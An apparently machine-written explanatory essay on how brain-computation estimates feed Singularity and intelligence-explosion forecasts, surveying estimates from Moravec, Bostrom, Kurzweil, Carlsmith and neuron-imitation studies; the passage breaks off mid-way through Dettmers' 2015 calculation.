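# How a slower path to human-level AI would change Singularity projections

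## The argument from brain hardware to the Singularity

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical future point when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and earlier models of the future no longer apply. Many forecasters predict its date by comparing computers with the human brain. They estimate how much computing the brain does, extrapolate the growth of computer hardware to find when a machine will match it, and expect AI with human abilities soon afterwards, followed by runaway progress. Any of these steps could take longer than they assume, and the consequences depend on which one does.

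### Four terms that are easy to confuse

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the word "Singularity" into wide use with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). John von Neumann had spoken of a "singularity" in the 1950s, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress that keeps accelerating. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the Singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He described four possible routes to a Singularity: AI, large computer networks, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind.

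An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that capability rises faster and faster. The idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could build a better machine, which could build a better one again. Chan, Winter and colleagues give a rough scale for this in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), where AI compresses years of AI advances into months or less. The advances could be in hardware or software, but the paper concentrates on software because an improved AI system can start work on its successor almost at once, while better chips usually have to wait years for manufacturing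 and construction.

Some authors use "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" to mean the same thing. *The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, uses "singularity" for Good's mechanism. In Vinge's sense of "singularity", either could happen without the other. Biologically enhanced people might drive progress without machine feedback, and a feedback loop among AI systems might run for a while and then slow to a stop before it produced anything far beyond human ability.

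Human-level AI is AI that can do the cognitive work a human can do. Chalmers defines it as AI at least as intelligent as an average human and adds two higher levels: AI+, which exceeds the most intelligent human, and AI++, which exceeds that human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. An intelligence explosion would have to progress from human-level AI to AI++.

Transformative AI is instead defined by having an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution, whether or not it resembles a human mind. A collection of narrow programs could in principle qualify with no human-level AI among them. An explosion does not strictly need human-level AI to start it either. Chalmers notes that a system well below human level overall could start the loop if it were good enough at building improved systems, and Chan and colleagues think that AI companies may automate their own research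 before most other work.

### Brains and computers in the same units

A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals from other neurons and, when the combined input is strong enough, sends out a brief electrical pulse called a spike. Neurons do most of their long-distance signalling with spikes. A synapse is the junction where one neuron's signal acts on the next. Synapses vary in strength, learning changes those strengths, and much of the brain's memory probably lies in them. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives round figures of 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and says a single neuron can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second.

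The usual measure of computing speed is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. Each operation is a simple calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP without the "/s" is the total number of operations in a job. Older authors often count "operations" or instructions instead, and Moravec uses MIPS, millions of instructions per second. These units don't convert exactly, but the mismatch is usually small compared with the disagreement about the brain's computing speed.

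An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of a thousand. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude, so authors write them as powers of ten, such as 10^14, which is a one followed by fourteen zeros.

### The argument in four premises

Written out, the argument runs:

1. The brain's computing capacity is about C.
2. Hardware of capacity C becomes affordable by a certain date.
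3. Human-level AI follows within a bounded software lag.
4. Human-level AI leads to an intelligence explosion.

Hardware parity is the point at which a computer of a stated price matches the estimate C, and the software lag is the time between parity and the first human-level AI. The predicted date is then a sum:

date of explosion = date of hardware parity + software lag + time from human-level AI to explosion

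Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, gives a compact version of the argument, which he attributes to Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and James Martin. Cheap processors with human capacity arrive by, for example, 2040, and human-level AI follows within 30 years, so an intelligence explosion occurs by 2070. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, give a similar argument with a software lag of two decades. The lag seems to be the least certain of these numbers. Both versions also combine the first two premises, which obscures that a date like 2040 depends on two unrelated quantities, one from neuroscience and one from the economics of chips.

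Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimates the brain's computing power by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per synapse per second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounds to 10^17 operations per second. He regards this as close to an upper limit and uses Moravec's figure of 10^14 as the lower one. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, about six doublings short of the low estimate and about sixteen short of the high one. Bostrom assumed that speed would double every 12 to 18 months, in line with Moore's law (the observed regular doubling of what chips can do). He therefore projected that computers would reach the low estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024. All of those dates have passed. Anyone who accepts his method and thinks that human-level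 AI has still not arrived must attribute the delay to the price of the machines, to the software, or to an underestimate of the brain's computing power.

Projections of parity usually give too little attention to price. Katja Grace (2015), writing for the research project AI Impacts, lists what the date depends on: the price of hardware, how fast that price falls, how much hardware it takes to do what the brain does, and how much anyone is likely to pay. Bostrom's dates are for the best supercomputers, and he allowed up to another decade before AI researchers would have such machines to themselves. Moravec also considered price, arguing that nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) predicts that the necessary hardware will reach cheap machines only in the 2020s.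 Using cheap machines rather than the best ones as the standard is enough to delay the projected date by more than a decade.

Everyone agrees that software takes some time, but the argument also needs the third premise's claim that this time is bounded. Moravec thought that the growth of computing power sets the pace for intelligent machines, which would keep the lag short. Vinge expected a tricky process with many false starts, so he thought the first such machines would come after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. Good thought that the designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, and faster hardware does not guarantee that they will.

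Good's reasoning supports the fourth premise, but it needs an extra assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis fails, a 10 per cent improvement might make possible only a 5 per cent improvement in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The gains would then compound towards a limit about 21 per cent above the starting point. Chalmers traces a different argument, about speed alone, to Solomonoff. If AI designers need two years of their own working time to double their speed, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next one year, and the next six months. Speed would become infinite within four years if physics allowed it. Physical limits rule this out, but the contrast shows how strongly the outcome depends on whether each round of improvement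 makes the next one harder or easier.

### Who rejects which premise

Some critics think that the estimates of the brain's computing power (premise 1) are far too low. Vinge reports that a minority at a 1992 workshop conjectured that single neurons compute much more than most people believe. He allowed that there might never be a Singularity if they were right. More radically, J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued, on different grounds, that no amount of ordinary computation could match human thought. Chalmers replies that an artificial system need not be a conventional computer, and could use whatever physical processes the brain uses. A Singularity may then still be possible, but this reply does little to support the hardware argument, because another kind of machine need not get cheaper at the rate computer chips do. John Searle's objection that a perfect imitation of a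 brain might still have no mind is less serious, because a system that behaves superintelligently will change the world whether or not it understands anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour.

Doubts about affordable hardware (premise 2) concern whether Moore's law will continue. Bostrom himself gave it little predictive power beyond about fifteen years. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) cites an economic review which found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry sustained the doublings only by using far more labour and money, which it can't keep increasing indefinitely.

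The software lag (premise 3) has drawn most of the criticism. Sandberg names Jaron Lanier, Douglas Hofstadter and Chalmers among its critics, and Chalmers calls software, not hardware, the biggest bottleneck. In a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whether the median researcher's computer sets the pace of progress. If it does, Hanson observed, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest would greatly speed up progress.

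Thorstad disputes the explosion (premise 4). He grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that there is good enough evidence for the long period of accelerating growth that would have to follow. He argues that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, and that this should be true of AI research too. Other sceptics doubt that AI could build better chips quickly enough. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* answers that software improvements on existing chips might suffice. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes some version of the loop as already at work, since AI companies report that using AI speeds up their research. It reserves "explosion" for a loop that would keep accelerating progress with no growth in computing power or human researchers. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains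 have not yet reached the threshold for this but are probably getting close.

### Four ways the path could be slower

Matching the brain may take more hardware than forecasters thought. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that his estimate in the 1970s was about 10^12 operations per second, which AI researchers of the day found horribly pessimistic. His later estimate is a hundred times higher. A higher estimate delays parity with the brain without changing how fast hardware improves.

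Hardware may also improve more slowly than projected. It would then match the brain later, even if the estimate of the brain's computing power was right. If that estimate was wrong, the error shifts the date by more years when each doubling takes longer.

Software may lag behind hardware, in which case computers reach parity with the brain on schedule but little happens at first. Chips keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. The result is a hardware overhang, meaning that when human-level AI finally appears, the world already has much more computing power than one copy needs.

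People may slow development on purpose. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacles to a singularity are that people will stop wanting to build such systems or will actively prevent it. Vinge thought prevention was hopeless because any country that banned the technology would only ensure that someone else got it first. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy reasoned the same way about the United States government when Chalmers discussed the matter with them. Chan and colleagues nevertheless urge policymakers to develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion. Halting AI research while chip factories keep running would resemble a software lag and produce the same overhang, whereas limiting chips would resemble slow hardware progress.

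### Date, speed and whether it happens

A slower path to human-level AI could change when the Singularity happens, how quickly AI goes from human level to something far beyond it, and whether the Singularity happens at all. People often use evidence about one of these questions to argue about another.

If matching the brain takes a thousand times more computing power than Moravec supposed, and hardware keeps growing, parity is postponed by the time that ten doublings take. That delay changes the projected date of the Singularity, but it is not evidence against the feedback loop. Human-level AI could also arrive ahead of every forecast and still not lead to an explosion, because its arrival does not establish the proportionality thesis. Chalmers, for example, wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, yet he took the prospect of an explosion very seriously.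 Thorstad grants that AI may approach the human level but rejects the explosion.

Shulman and Sandberg argued that if software is what holds AI back, a later arrival should make for a sharper transition, because of the overhang of computing power built up in the meantime. This runs against the intuition that a slow approach leads to a slow transition, with plenty of time to adjust. A delay caused by slow hardware builds up no such overhang. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the year in which human-level AI arrives and still have good reason to expect quite different rates of change in the decades after it.

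The three are distinct but not independent. A finite delay does not itself prevent the Singularity, but it allows more time for something else that could. Chalmers's examples are a nuclear war that sets technology back enormously and a collective decision that the Singularity would be a bad idea.

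## How the brain's computing capacity is estimated

The hardware argument starts from an estimate of the brain's computing capacity. A computer's speed can be measured by counting the floating-point operations it performs per second (FLOP/s). Neurons don't perform these operations, so researchers estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do something the brain does. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey of published estimates, lists figures from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. Much of that range comes from different assumptions about what the computer has to do.

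### Three meanings of "capacity"

The brain's "capacity" can mean a speed sufficient for the brain's tasks. A computer that fast, with the right program, could take in the same information as a person and respond equally well. Capacity can also mean the speed required to copy the brain's mechanism by simulating neurons, or even molecules, at a chosen level of detail. Or it can mean the lowest speed at which any program could do the brain's tasks, even if the program didn't resemble a brain.

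Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, mainly asks how much computing power would be enough to match the brain. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, carried out the study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge across a river when the builder knows of only one existing bridge there. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but the count doesn't show how many fewer would do. If it is steel, its "equivalent" in bricks is undefined until the builder specifies what the new bridge must be able to do.

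A forecaster can use an estimate of the processing speed sufficient for human-level AI to work out when slow hardware can no longer explain its absence. Human-level AI could arrive before that date, because a more efficient program could run on a slower machine. For the same reason, a very high estimate of the speed needed to copy the brain's mechanism is poor evidence that human-level AI is far off.

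None of Carlsmith's methods measures the minimum directly. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, a machine that could do everything a brain does would need nearly as much computing capacity as the brain. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim.

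### Counting signals at synapses

Carlsmith's mechanistic method estimates the cost of modelling the brain's signals closely enough to reproduce what it can do. He reasons that a process inside a cell can affect the brain's tasks only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry. For signals at synapses the calculation is:

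FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × FLOP per spike

One estimate of the brain's computing capacity multiplies the number of synapses (10^14 to 10^15) by the spikes per second (0.1 to 1) and the FLOP per spike (1 to 100). The lowest values give 10^13 FLOP/s, and the highest give 10^17 FLOP/s.

Many older estimates assume that neurons average around 100 spikes a second. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the brain doesn't have enough energy to sustain that average. Carlsmith relies on a 2003 calculation by Lennie, who found that an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. An average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

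Assuming a lower signaling rate greatly reduces estimates of the brain's computing capacity. Bostrom's 1998 estimate of about 10^17 operations a second assumed 100 signals a second at every synapse. With one signal a second, the same multiplication gives 2.5 × 10^15. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known popular forecaster of the Singularity, multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations a second and got 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. At one calculation a second per connection, the result is 10^14.

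Carlsmith found that simple estimates of this kind range from about 10^12 to 10^17 and differ mainly in their synapse counts and firing rates. They all use the same method, so their rough agreement is weak evidence for it, and all of them are unreliable if the method is wrong.

The computation needed per spike is harder to check than the firing rate. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A computer can do this with one addition, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers are precise enough, though a standard FLOP uses 32 bits. Sarpeshkar estimated in 2010 that it takes 40 FLOP to follow how each spike's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP covers that and leaves some room for complications he may have missed.

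A full estimate must also include the computation that determines when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a model may have to update every neuron each millisecond, while it can update a synapse only when a spike arrives. Eugene Izhikevich's simplified neuron model takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. The older Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the electric currents through a neuron's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model has more detail than the brain's tasks require, so he uses it as his upper figure.

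He allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning. He expects the brain's other signals to add little, because many of the chemical ones spread slowly and act on whole groups of cells. Glial cells, which support the neurons and may also process some information, are about as numerous as neurons. If modeling a glial cell took as much computation as modeling a neuron, including glial cells would probably less than double the total. All these additions are small compared with a range of four orders of magnitude, so the overall estimate is still 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

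Different assumptions give higher totals. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would make 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, and each update might take several FLOP. If a neuron's branches do a lot of their own processing, the total could reach about 10^21 FLOP per second.

Neuroscientists don't yet know which assumptions are right. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. This failure shows how little anyone knows about which details matter, and the computation needed per spike depends on those details. It isn't evidence that neurons take a lot of computation to model, because a shortage of FLOP/s doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

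Better recordings of the brain might not be enough to determine its computing capacity. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscientific methods to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, where they could observe and alter every part. The methods revealed interesting structure in the data but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information.

Because there is so little evidence, a researcher's estimate depends heavily on their starting assumptions. Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted took simple models as the default and wanted strong reasons for adding anything. Others started from the full biological complexity of the neuron and wanted proof that each simplification was justified. Several acknowledged that scientists' views on the subject come partly from gut feeling or from the tradition they trained in.

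### Scaling up from the retina

A different approach is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, measure how much computing the job takes, and scale up to the whole brain. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, applied it to the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying information about edges or motion in one patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
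2. A robot vision program takes about 100 instructions to make one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

The third step, in which Moravec scales by volume, needs the most scrutiny. He says that the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, or 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neuron count would give 10^12 instructions a second, a hundredth of his figure. Scaling by volume therefore assumes that the average brain neuron does 100 times as much work as a retinal one, at 1,000 instructions a second instead of 10. That may be reasonable if neurons elsewhere in the brain have many more connections, but measuring the retina can't establish it.

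The second step is also uncertain, because a program that finds edges and motion may not do everything the retina does. Some deep neural networks that imitate single neurons, including the retina's output cells, need 10^7 to 10^10 FLOP/s per cell. Even at 10^7, the retina's million output cells would need 10^13 FLOP/s, ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaling that by 100,000 gives 10^18 FLOP/s for the brain.

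However, models that need much less computation also do well. In a 2016 talk, the neuroscientist Markus Meister described a simple model that predicted the output cells' responses to a film with a correlation of about 80 per cent. The cells' responses to repeated showings correlated with each other at only 85 to 90 per cent, so a model that used more computation could improve on the simple one only slightly. Carlsmith treats the networks that need more computation as very weak evidence for a higher total.

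Moravec checks his estimate against the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialised chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer, about one-thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, which would make the two about equal. But Moravec had no independent measurement of that efficiency. If the brain's capacity were ten times higher, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would fit the match just as well, so the comparison does little to confirm his figure.

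Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions a second is for efficient programs that reproduce the combined function of groups of about a thousand neurons. He did not claim that this would be enough to copy the brain. He thought 1,000 instructions a second was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, since a neuron can fire that often. Evidence that neurons are more complicated than he allowed would therefore count against his estimate only if the extra complexity changed what such a group can do.

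Other functional estimates are close to Moravec's. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil used computer models of how the brain locates sounds to estimate its capacity at 10^14 calculations a second. He also cited a simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, that required 10^8 calculations a second for 10,000 neurons. That is 10^4 per neuron, or 10^15 for a brain of 10^11 neurons. In 2012 he again estimated 10^14, this time from the work done by small pattern-recognising units in the cortex. Eric Drexler compared deep-learning systems with the parts of the brain that do similar jobs and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity.

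Kurzweil's best-known projections in the 2005 book use a higher number. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he put all living human intelligence at about 10^26 calculations a second. That is about 1.5 × 10^16 for each of the roughly 6.5 billion people then alive, or some fifteen times the higher of his two functional estimates. For a simulation detailed enough to reproduce an individual's personality, he allowed up to 10^19 calculations a second, based on 10^16 synaptic events a second and 1,000 calculations for each event. The book's figures therefore differ by as much as a factor of 100,000, so a reference to "Kurzweil's estimate" is ambiguous unless it specifies which one.

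### Copying the brain in finer detail

Whole brain emulation means reproducing a brain in software by simulating its parts. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), estimated how much computing it would take at different levels of detail. Their levels include:

- populations of neurons, treated as a network: 10^15 FLOP/s
- individual neurons and their spikes: 10^18
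- the electrical behaviour of neurons in detail (electrophysiology): 10^22
- the chemicals of the cell's metabolism (the metabolome): 10^25
- the states of protein complexes: 10^27
- the random behaviour of single molecules: 10^43

These figures span 28 orders of magnitude because each is the computing power needed for a different simulation. The uncertainty is about which simulation would be good enough. For example, Henry Markram, who led large brain-simulation projects, gave 10^18 FLOP/s in 2012 for a very detailed simulation, and about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s in 2018 for one that followed the brain's molecules.

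In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, the consensus seemed to be that emulating a brain requires a level of detail between spikes and the metabolome, or 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Carlsmith notes that strong selection effects probably shaped who attended. He also finds the 10^18 figure for spikes inconsistent with the rest of Sandberg and Bostrom's calculations. Their usual method would multiply 10^15 parts by 10 FLOP each and 1,000 time-steps a second, giving 10^19 FLOP/s.

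Emulating a brain requires more detail than human-level AI does. A team that copies a brain without understanding it can't tell which features are safe to drop, so it has good reason to keep too many, while engineers who build a system to do the same tasks only have to get the tasks right. A forecaster who uses 10^25 FLOP/s as the brain's capacity is in effect assuming that human-level AI must track metabolism inside neurons, and the other methods give little support for that assumption.

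### The ceiling set by energy

The brain runs on about 20 watts, which limits how much computing it can do. Under Landauer's principle, erasing a bit must release at least a minimum amount of heat, which depends on temperature. A circuit that replaces two digits with their sum erases information irreversibly, because the sum alone doesn't determine the original digits. Dividing the brain's power by the minimum energy per bit gives the largest number of bits it could erase each second.

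*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts the limit at about 3.5 × 10^20 irreversible bit operations per joule at 300 kelvin, slightly cooler than body temperature. A watt is a joule per second, so a 20-watt brain could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 of these operations per second. Sandberg (2016) got 1.6 × 10^22 because he used a smaller value for the minimum energy per operation, but the difference hardly matters at this level of precision.

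Converting this ceiling into FLOP/s takes further assumptions. A single FLOP on an ordinary computer involves many bit operations, so the corresponding number of FLOP/s may be well below 10^22. But simulating a physical process, such as a hurricane, can take far more operations than the process itself performs, so a metabolome-level emulation can require 10^25 FLOP/s without breaking any law of physics. Carlsmith doesn't consider the energy argument conclusive, but he and several of the experts he consulted doubt that matching the brain would take more computation than it allows.

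The brain almost certainly processes far less information than thermodynamics would allow for the energy it uses. Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and nerve cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy per bit. If that held for the whole brain, it would process very roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits a second.

In *Brain limits* (1989), Ralph Merkle based his estimate on the energy that real nerve impulses use. An impulse dissipates about 5 × 10^-15 joules for each millimetre it travels along a nerve fibre with an insulating sheath, so a 10-watt brain can power at most 2 × 10^15 of these one-millimetre steps a second. Merkle estimated a similar number of synaptic operations. His figure is close to Carlsmith's upper count of 10^15 spikes reaching synapses each second. This agreement supports the count but doesn't show how many FLOP each spike reaching a synapse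 is worth.

Carlsmith's communication method compares how fast the brain and existing computers move information, rather than how fast they calculate. AI Impacts used this approach to estimate the brain's capacity at about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The estimate assumes that the brain has the same ratio of calculation to communication as a small group of supercomputers. AI Impacts had not investigated whether this assumption holds, and Carlsmith had not checked estimates of this kind.

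### Carlsmith's conclusions and the figures still in use

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and gives the mechanistic estimates the most weight. He thinks that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed below 10 per cent. The requirement could well lie between these two figures, so a forecaster who wants to be confident that the hardware is sufficient would need to assume more than 10^15 FLOP/s.

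He warns that he is not a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. The experts he spoke to were not a representative sample, and he suspects that how he found them favoured people sympathetic to lower figures. He also assumes that the computer has all the memory and communication speed it can use, which real machines often lack.

Carlsmith's estimates are for the computing power needed to run a finished system, not to create one. In 2020, a chip that cost about $10,000 could perform 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, with a budget of about $1 billion, 4 × 10^17. Existing machines therefore covered the range he found most plausible. He said this did not mean that AI systems as capable as the brain would arrive soon.

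Recent work still relies on estimates rather than a measurement. In 2026, Sharma still uses 10^16 FLOP/s per brain, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17, to express the world's computing power roughly in human brains. He attributes the width of this range to disagreement about which events in the brain count as operations. By his account, counting only the spikes that cross synapses gives the low end, 10^15. This is the top of Carlsmith's range for the same count, because Carlsmith allows for fewer synapses and slower firing. Sharma's range therefore excludes the two orders of magnitude below 10^15 that Carlsmith considers plausible.

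In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) mostly avoids the problem by counting AI systems as individuals based on the roles they fill. He notes that counting basic computations requires some sense of what different numbers of them mean.

The table lists the main estimates and the question each one helps answer. None of them estimates the minimum computing power needed for human-level AI.

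| Estimate | Operations per second | Method | What the figure is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brain limits* (1989) | at most 2 × 10^15 | Energy cost of nerve impulses | Signals the brain can afford to send |
| Moravec (1998) | 10^14 | Functional, from the retina | Enough to do the brain's tasks |
| Bostrom (1998) | 10^17 | Mechanistic, at 100 signals a second | Near the upper limit of what the brain's tasks could need |
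| Kurzweil (2005), functional | 10^14 to 10^15 | Functional, from hearing and the cerebellum | Enough to do the brain's tasks |
| Kurzweil (2005), detailed | up to 10^19 | Mechanistic, with 1,000 calculations per synaptic event | Copying an individual's personality |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | 10^15 to 10^43 | Simulation at different levels of detail | Copying the brain's mechanism |
| Sandberg (2016) | at most 1.6 × 10^22 | Landauer's principle | Irreversible operations the brain can perform |
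| AI Impacts | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | Communication | FLOP/s of a computer that moves information as fast as the brain |
| Carlsmith (2020) | 10^13 to 10^17 | Mechanistic, at 0.1 to 1 spikes a second | Enough to do the brain's tasks |
| Sharma (2026) | 10^16 (range 10^15 to 10^17) | Taken from earlier reviews | A rough unit of comparison |

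## How assumptions about wiring and organisation move the estimate

Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s depends on fairly simple assumptions: each neuron adds up the spikes that reach it, a modest amount of arithmetic determines when it fires, and the computer has all the memory and communication speed it needs. Any of these may be wrong. Single neurons may do far more than add, a computer may run short of memory or bandwidth long before processing power, and the brain may rely on processes that would not appear in a wiring diagram. Some of these errors would change the estimate by a factor of two, others by a thousand or more.

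### How much one neuron computes

A neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, collects its inputs along branching fibres called dendrites. In the simplest models, dendrites only carry the inputs to the cell body, which adds them up. In real cells, inputs that arrive close together on one branch can strengthen each other. Much of this effect comes from NMDA receptors, channels at the synapse that let more current through when the voltage around them is already high. If these interactions matter a lot, counting one addition per spike misses most of the cell's computation.

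Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to find out how large an artificial neural network has to be to imitate one neuron. They used a detailed simulation of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, with a dozen ion channels in each segment of its dendrites. They fed it random spikes, recorded its voltage and output spikes, and trained networks to predict the output from the input, one millisecond at a time.

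They scored the spike predictions by AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher chance of a spike to a random millisecond in which the cell fired than to a random one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1. For an integrate-and-fire neuron, a textbook model that adds its inputs and fires at a threshold, a network with a single hidden unit scored 0.997. The pyramidal cell was much harder to predict. Fully connected networks failed, however deep or wide, but a temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 channels succeeded, scoring 0.991. Networks of this type carry no memory from one moment to the next and compute each output from a window of past inputs. The 2021 journal version of *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* gives the necessary depth as five to eight layers.

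Most of the depth came from the NMDA receptors. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed them from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units matched it equally well.

Imitating every neuron in the brain with one of the deeper networks would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, four orders of magnitude above the top of Carlsmith's range, but the brain may need much less computation. Each network has about 10 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. If each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, imitating one neuron takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, and the brain has about 10^11 neurons. Beniaguev and colleagues warned that the size of their network is only an upper bound on the complexity of the neuron. They had searched only two kinds of network, and a much smaller one might do just as well.

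Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found a much smaller one. They trained their model, the ELM neuron, on the same simulated cell. At each millisecond it goes through four steps:

1. Each of the cell's 1,278 inputs leaves a trace that fades over about 5 milliseconds.
2. A small network with one hidden layer combines these traces with the contents of about 20 memory units.
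3. The result updates the memory units, each of which fades at its own rate.
4. A weighted sum of the memory units gives the predicted voltage and the chance of a spike.

The ELM neuron passed the 0.991 mark with 53,000 parameters. Nearly all of them connect the 1,278 inputs to the hidden layer, so Spieler and colleagues also built the Branch-ELM, which first sums neighbouring inputs along 45 artificial branches. It passed with 8,100 parameters, and a smaller version passed with 5,300. For comparison, they trained an LSTM, a standard type of network with memory that dates from 1997, which passed with 266,000.

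The table converts these sizes into the amount of computation required. The ELM rows use the published counts of 55 million and 18 million FLOP to process half a second of the cell's activity. The other rows are based on an assumption of two FLOP per parameter per millisecond.

| Imitation of the same simulated cell | Parameters | FLOP/s for one neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
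| Temporal convolutional network | 10 million | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 5 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^19 |
| ELM | 53,000 | 1 × 10^8 | 1 × 10^19 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,100 | 4 × 10^7 | 4 × 10^18 |

A better model of the same neuron lowered the estimate of its complexity by a factor of about 500. Much of the apparent complexity came from the first successful model, which had to reconstruct from old inputs what a network with memory carries forward. Even an off-the-shelf LSTM lowers the estimate by a factor of 40. The Branch-ELM may not be the smallest model possible either, so the estimate could fall further.

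However, an integrate-and-fire model, the simplest picture of a neuron, scored only 0.912 when Spieler and colleagues fitted it to the same data, and the ELM neuron got significantly worse without its hidden layer. Dendrites therefore do something that plain addition misses, but it is much less clear whether the brain's abilities depend on it. The modellers chose the 0.991 mark themselves, and Spieler and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the model depends on what counts as a good enough fit.

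The whole-brain totals in the table could be too high or too low. Most of the brain's neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with a handful of short dendrites, so treating all 10^11 as large pyramidal cells overstates the computation required. The models also raise the estimate by processing every input each millisecond, even when nothing has arrived. But a real pyramidal cell has several times more synapses than the 1,278 modelled, and none of the totals includes the computation needed for learning.

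### The argument for 10^21 FLOP/s

Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, had arrived at a similar total in 2015 without training any imitation. He concluded that a Singularity this century was unlikely. His starting point was a likeness between neurons and convolutional networks, which pass small filters over their input and combine the results. Dendrites can produce local spikes of their own, and Dettmers compared these with a stage in such networks that keeps the strongest signal in each neighbourhood. He then multiplied:

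86 billion neurons × 200 time-steps a second × (10,000 synapses × 5 time-steps) × (250 dendritic branches × 5 time-steps) ≈ 10^21 FLOP/s

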